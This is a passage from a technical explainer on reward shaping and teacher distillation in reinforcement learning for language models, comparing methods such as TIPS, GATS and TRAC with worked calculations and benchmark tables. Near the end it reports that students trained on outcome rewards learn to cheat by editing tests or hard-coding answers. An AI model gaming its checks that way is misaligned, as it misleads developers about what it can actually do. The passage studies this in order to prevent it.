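where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each move forward, a move back now costs the same 3, and riding in circles earns nothing extra. Their theorem states that adding $F$ to the task's own reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. They also showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change is safe in general. Any other bonus can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

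The proof takes one line. Over a rollout that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign for the move into the state and a minus sign for the move out of it, so the two terms cancel. If the final potential is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

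The final potential must be 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a goal worth 0 and another to a goal worth 100. If the first goal has a potential of 1,000 and the second has a potential of 10, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, and the agent learns to choose the wrong goal.

A designer can build the potential from a teacher's demonstrations. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, gave a state and action a high potential if the demonstrator had taken the same action in a similar state:

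$$\Phi(s, a) = \max_{(s^d,\, a)} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma}\,\lVert s - s^d \rVert^2\right)$$

The maximum covers all demonstrated states $s^d$ in which the demonstrator took action $a$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, as in their pole-balancing task, the potential is 1 for an identical state, 0.90 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.54 at 0.5. One demonstration of 128 steps made learning much faster. In a version of Super Mario Bros, shaping helped even though the demonstrator played poorly, because the game's score still determined what counted as good play.

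This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the sum is $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$, which varies with the first action. An agent must add $\Phi$ back to its learned values before using them to compare actions. Otherwise the shaping would penalize the actions that the demonstrator took.

### Why the safe bonus does nothing in ordinary GRPO

Yang and colleagues note that $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models, and the starting state is the prompt. The bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$ for every rollout on that prompt. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean reward, and the constant doesn't affect the standard deviation. Potential-based shaping therefore has no effect on the advantages if each rollout gets a single reward for the whole trajectory. It can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to each step separately.

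When every rollout in a group fails, a whole-trajectory reward can produce a learning signal in ordinary GRPO only if it differs between the failures. A reward that differs between them can't be potential-based, so a developer who wants the student to learn from such groups has to give up the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, use the theorem with step-level credit. Their students answer questions with a search engine, and a turn consists of some reasoning, a search and its results. The potential is the logarithm of the probability that a teacher model gives to the correct answer after reading the rollout so far, so a turn earns

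$$\Delta_k = \alpha\left[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})\right]$$

where $S_k$ is the text up to the end of turn $k$ and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The method needs the correct answer but no reference trajectory. The teacher isn't a stronger model either. It is a frozen copy of the student, which the program replaces with a newer copy every 200 updates or so.

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, the teacher initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.02, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In one rollout, the model finds the director, repeats the search to no effect, and then finds the birthplace. In another, it makes three useless searches.

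| Turn | Teacher's probability, useful rollout | Bonus | Teacher's probability, useless rollout | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Second search | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Third search | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Final answer (potential set to 0) | – | 0.02 | – | 0.39 |
| Total | | 0.39 | | 0.39 |

The totals are equal, as the theorem requires, but the useful rollout's bonuses arrive with the searches that earned them.

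Xie and colleagues train with PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come from each point in a rollout. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. A perfect critic would also predict the potential, so the potential would again cancel out of the advantage. The benefit must therefore come from making the reward easier for an imperfect critic to predict. Klassen points out that if the potential equalled the best achievable future reward, the critic would have nothing left to predict.

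On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 41.7% with TIPS and 37.3% with PPO on outcome rewards alone, a relative improvement of 11.8%. The largest gains came on questions that need several searches, such as those in 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 32.9% to 43.0%. GRPO scored 28.5%, but its training collapsed partway through, so PPO is the better baseline. When Xie and colleagues gave PPO a plain bonus for correct tool use instead of the teacher's score, the average fell to 29.5%. Scoring with the teacher added about 12% to the computation.

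By the theorem, any potential should leave the optimal policy unchanged, but training may still fail to find that policy. When Xie and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with a Qwen3-4B model that answered more questions correctly than the student, the student's average dropped to 30.0%, well below PPO without a teacher. The drop must therefore come from how training proceeds. A different model's probabilities may be a poor guide to what this student can do with a search result.

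### How much better another method has to be

A plain bonus for matching the teacher has no such guarantee, and its effect on the optimum is easy to calculate. MENTOR gives 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for using the teacher's set of tools. Suppose the teacher's method succeeds with probability $p$ when the student uses it, and a different method, with different tools, succeeds with probability $q$. If all calls are valid, the different method earns more on average only if

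$$0.7\,q > 0.7\,p + 0.3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q - p > \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.43$$

An alternative method has to succeed 43 percentage points more often than the teacher's to get a higher average reward. If the teacher's method works 50% of the time and the alternative works 90% of the time, their average rewards are 0.65 and 0.63, so training favours the teacher's method. If the teacher's method works more than 57% of the time, even an alternative that always works gets a lower average reward.

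Under these weights, a rollout with a right answer still always scores higher than one with a wrong answer. A designer who checks only this would miss the problem, which appears when the student has to choose between methods without knowing whether either will succeed on that attempt.

Lowering the alignment weight to 0.1 reduces the margin to 14 points, and raising the weight to 0.5 increases the margin to 71. Choi and colleagues found in their weight ablation that such changes moved task scores by about a point at most, so the margin probably mattered little for problems that a student solves with a few calculator functions. It should matter more where the teacher's method suits the teacher better than the student, or where a much better method exists.

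### When every rollout fails, the weight disappears

The 43-point margin assumes that some answers are right. If every rollout in a group is wrong and all the calls are valid, the alignment weight cancels, as $\lambda$ did in the shop example. With $a_i$ equal to 1 if rollout $i$ matches the teacher's tools and 0 otherwise, MENTOR's reward is $0.3\,a_i + 0.1$, and the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(0.3\,a_i + 0.1) - (0.3\,\bar a + 0.1)}{0.3\,\sigma_a} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{\sigma_a}$$

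where $\bar a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the matches. Training reinforces every token in the matching rollouts, including the mistakes that led to their wrong answers.

Multiplying the two rewards means that imitation earns nothing when the answer is wrong. Damani and colleagues did this with their discriminator's score, and AutoTraj has a similar effect because it gives no bonus to completely wrong answers. But when every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are 0, so the student again learns nothing from the group.

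### Imitating first

Another option is for the student to learn from the teacher first and then train on outcome rewards alone. This needs no weight to balance the two rewards, and the final stage has no bonus that could favour the teacher's method over a better one. SRL followed by RLVR had the best average in Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) favour sequential training in the title of their paper on on-policy distillation and RLVR, *Sequential Beats Joint*.

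Running outcome training second doesn't repair a bad first stage, however. When Deng and colleagues ran RLVR after SFT had damaged the student, its average score barely recovered. Outcome training can reinforce only what the student still tries, so it may never rediscover methods that the first stage made very rare. It can also amplify faults from the first stage, as it did with the cheating in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

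### GATS: withdrawing the teacher as the student catches up

A fixed switch between stages can come too early or too late. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, let the student's progress decide. Their method, GATS, adds an on-policy distillation loss to GRPO's loss with the weight

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(1 - \frac{M_{S,t}}{M_T},\; 0\right)$$

where $M_{S,t}$ is the student's recent success rate on the training tasks and $M_T$ is the teacher's success rate at the end of its own training. If the teacher's rate is 0.59, the weight is 0.75 when the student succeeds 15% of the time and 0.25 when it succeeds 44% of the time. Once the student reaches 0.59, the program switches the teacher off for good and training continues with GRPO alone.

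The idea came from a short experiment on ALFWorld's household tasks. Huang and colleagues took checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter student from several stages of its training and trained each for 15 more updates, with and without a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher helped most when it was far ahead of the student and did harm once the student had overtaken it.

In the main experiments, the teachers are smaller than their students but were already trained on the tasks with GRPO. The table gives success rates averaged over household tasks, shopping and simulated science experiments. ATOD is another method that reduces the teacher's weight, but on a preset schedule.

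| Teacher and student | Teacher | GRPO alone | Fixed teacher weight | ATOD | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B | 40.9 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 49.7 | 64.8 |
| 1.5B and 14B | 40.9 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| 3B and 7B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

With a fixed weight, every student finished within two points of its teacher. For the 14-billion-parameter student, that was 21 points below what it achieved without a teacher. The outcome reward was present throughout, but it didn't raise the students above their teachers.

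Huang and colleagues also compared ways of reducing the weight, using the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and the 7-billion-parameter student. These averages cover three of the five test sets, and the first two rows come from the same three columns of the main results.

| Teacher's weight over 150 updates | Average success |
|---|---|
| Fixed throughout | 45.0 |
| No teacher | 54.1 |
| Fixed for 80 updates, then 0 | 57.2 |
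| Linear decline to 0 by update 80 | 63.5 |
| Linear decline to 0 by update 60 | 63.3 |
| Linear decline to 0 by update 40 | 59.6 |
| Linear decline to 0 by update 20 | 68.3 |
| GATS | 69.7 |

Every schedule that removed the teacher beat both keeping the teacher permanently and having no teacher. It is much less clear whether the weight should follow the measured gap. A linear decline over 20 updates came within 1.4 points of GATS, and the results for the other linear schedules look noisy. On the science tasks, the student scored 45.1% with a decline over 60 updates, 29.7% with 40 and 47.1% with 20. Chance seems the most likely reason for the much lower score at 40. Huang and colleagues tested each student three times, but those tests don't measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

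The science tasks raise another doubt. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter student succeeded on 10.9% of familiar science tasks and its smaller teacher on 12.8%. Although the teacher was barely better, GATS finished 10 points above GRPO alone. Either a brief period of guidance helps for some reason other than the teacher's higher success rate, or part of the gain is luck.

GATS does have a practical advantage over a linear schedule because nobody has to search for the right length. The teacher also needs only modest compute. Huang and colleagues counted the GPU time for training and running the 3-billion-parameter teacher, and compared the methods at the GPU time of a full GRPO run. GATS led GRPO by 13 to 18 percentage points in training success on all three kinds of task.

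A student that has caught up in average success rate may still be behind on some tasks and ahead on others, but GATS applies the same weight to all tasks.

### TRAC: discounting an unreliable teacher

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRAC*, keep the teacher throughout but reduce its influence where it seems unreliable. They start from the per-token score of on-policy distillation and multiply it by three numbers between 0 and 1:

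$$R^{\text{TRAC}} = \lambda^{\text{expert}} \cdot \lambda^{\text{disc}} \cdot \lambda^{\text{conf}} \cdot \left(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_S\right)$$

The first weight estimates whether the teacher can solve the problem. The program gives the teacher a correct solution and measures the teacher's average entropy over it, which is low when the teacher is sure of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. The weight is 1 if the entropy is below 0.1, 0 if it is above 1, and falls linearly in between. The confidence weight, $\lambda^{\text{conf}}$, is computed the same way from the teacher's entropy at each token the student writes, with limits of 0.2 and 1.5.

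The discrimination weight, $\lambda^{\text{disc}}$, depends on whether the teacher's probabilities agree with the outcomes. A correct rollout keeps its teacher scores only if the teacher assigns it a higher per-token probability than the group's wrong rollouts get on average, and a wrong rollout keeps them only if its probability is lower than that of the correct ones. This is useful because the teachers in Zhan and colleagues' results often scored a wrong attempt above a correct one.

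Suppose the teacher's entropy is 0.4 on the correct solution and 0.85 at one of the student's tokens. The expertise weight is then 0.67 and the confidence weight is 0.5. If the rollout passes the discrimination check, a teacher score of −1.5 counts as −0.5.

Wu and colleagues add this score to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the outcome reward, so the teacher's weight can't cancel when every attempt in a group fails. Their ablation, with Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, measures how much each choice affects scores on two years of AIME problems.

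| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6 | 20.2 |
| With unweighted teacher scores | 26.3 | 21.5 |
| With all three weights | 29.5 | 24.0 |
| The same, but added before normalisation | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| All three weights and a 32B teacher | 29.9 | 24.3 |

The unweighted teacher barely helped, and increasing the teacher's size from 8 to 32 billion parameters made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues say that adding the score before normalisation hurts performance because, when the weights suppress a rollout's teacher scores, that rollout ends up with a lower total than the others. That would be true if the suppressed scores were positive, but the student's tokens score below 0 on average in on-policy distillation, so suppressing the scores should more often raise the total. Either way, the rollout's ranking would depend on the teacher's confidence when it should depend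 on the student's work.

Across six students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, TRAC beat GRPO by 2.0 to 7.4 points on the average of six mathematics tests. It took 210 seconds per training step with the 8-billion-parameter student, compared with 185 for GRPO, but reached GRPO's best training accuracy in less than a third of the steps. TRAC trailed GRPO in one comparison, by 4.1 points on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-1.7B, though it led by 3.4 on AIME 2024 with the same model. Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe TRAC as superior across benchmarks. GRPO's 27.1 on AIME 2025 could be a misprint, because every other method tested with that model scored lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

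TRAC's only check against real outcomes also stops working when every rollout in a group fails. With no correct rollout for comparison, the program sets the discrimination weight to 1. The teacher's entropy is then the only protection, and it doesn't help when the teacher is confident and wrong.

### Balancing the two gradients

The weights in a loss function don't say how much each term will change the student. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, study the gradients themselves, in training that combines GRPO with distillation from a frozen copy of the student that can read the answer. Let $g_R$ and $g_D$ be the gradients of the reward and distillation losses, $\kappa$ the length of the first divided by the length of the second, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. If distillation has weight $\alpha$ and the reward has weight $1 - \alpha$,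 one small step changes the distillation loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_D \approx -\eta\,\lVert g_D \rVert^2 \left[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\kappa \cos\varphi\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss should fall, but it rises if $\cos\varphi$ is below $-\alpha / ((1-\alpha)\kappa)$. With equal weights and a $\kappa$ of 1,000, that limit is −0.001, which is an angle of 90.06 degrees. The student can then move away from the teacher even though the two gradients hardly conflict and half the nominal weight is on matching it.

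Jiang and colleagues measured ratios of up to 13,000, and simple mixing tended to end in collapse when the ratio was high. The ratio stayed fairly stable within a run but varied about tenfold between tasks, so a weight that works on one task may not work on another. A developer can measure the ratio on a small batch before starting a run.

The two gradients also conflict at about 40% of individual tokens in these experiments. For example, if a correct rollout contains "12 = x" where the teacher would have written "x = 12", the outcome reward makes the student's first token more likely and the teacher makes it less likely. Jiang and colleagues' M3 methods rescale the two signals to comparable size, then handle such conflicts in different ways. M3-Select drops the teacher's signal wherever it opposes the reward's, M3-Soft reduces it gradually, and a third version applies the two signals in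 separate steps. Dropping the teacher's signal was most useful at ratios above roughly 5,000, while reducing it often kept more of the teacher's useful guidance at lower ratios. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter student remained stable with M3-Select and M3-Soft, while the simple mixtures collapsed within 500 steps.

GRPO penalizes the correct steps in a failed rollout along with the wrong ones. A good teacher would favour those correct steps and so conflict with the reward. M3-Select drops the teacher's signal at every such conflict, so it would lose the signal where it could correct GRPO's mistake. This mask makes most sense when the teacher is less reliable than an outcome reward spread evenly over every token.

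If every rollout fails, the reward's gradient is zero, so it cannot conflict with the teacher's signal. M3-Select then keeps all of that signal, and TRAC keeps nearly all of it. Both methods limit the teacher's influence best when the student already succeeds sometimes.

### Training on outcomes alone

An outcome reward doesn't restrict how the student solves the task, so a student that finds a shorter solution than the teacher's, or one that suits it better, gets full credit. The student can also surpass the teacher, as the 7- and 14-billion-parameter students did in Huang and colleagues' experiments when trained with GRPO alone.

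Outcome rewards can also work from a lower starting success rate than the argument about vanishing advantages might suggest. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter student succeeded in one of 384 test episodes on its shopping tasks (0.26%). GRPO alone raised this to 61.2% in 150 updates. Each update used 128 rollouts, so at the initial rate the student would have succeeded about once every three updates. Training also sampled more randomly than the test did and may have included small penalties for invalid actions, both of which could have helped. Still, a low success rate means that a student needs a teacher only if the rate is so low that the student would almost never succeed within the training budget.

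Below that point, the student learns nothing from outcome rewards. A teacher can help a very weak student a lot, as ToolOPD did on household tasks. For students that already solved a fair share of their problems, the gain from a teacher was often only one to three points, which could sometimes disappear in a second training run.

The other weakness of an outcome reward is that its checker can be fooled. A known numerical answer is hard to fake, although a student can still guess it. A test is much easier to exploit if the student can edit it or satisfy it with hard-coded answers, and more training produces more cheating. In Damani and colleagues' Countdown experiment, requiring the student to match demonstrations that were mostly honest, as well as pass the test, almost eliminated the cheating. A developer who doesn't trust the test may therefore have good reason to keep the teacher even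 after the student no longer needs help finding solutions.
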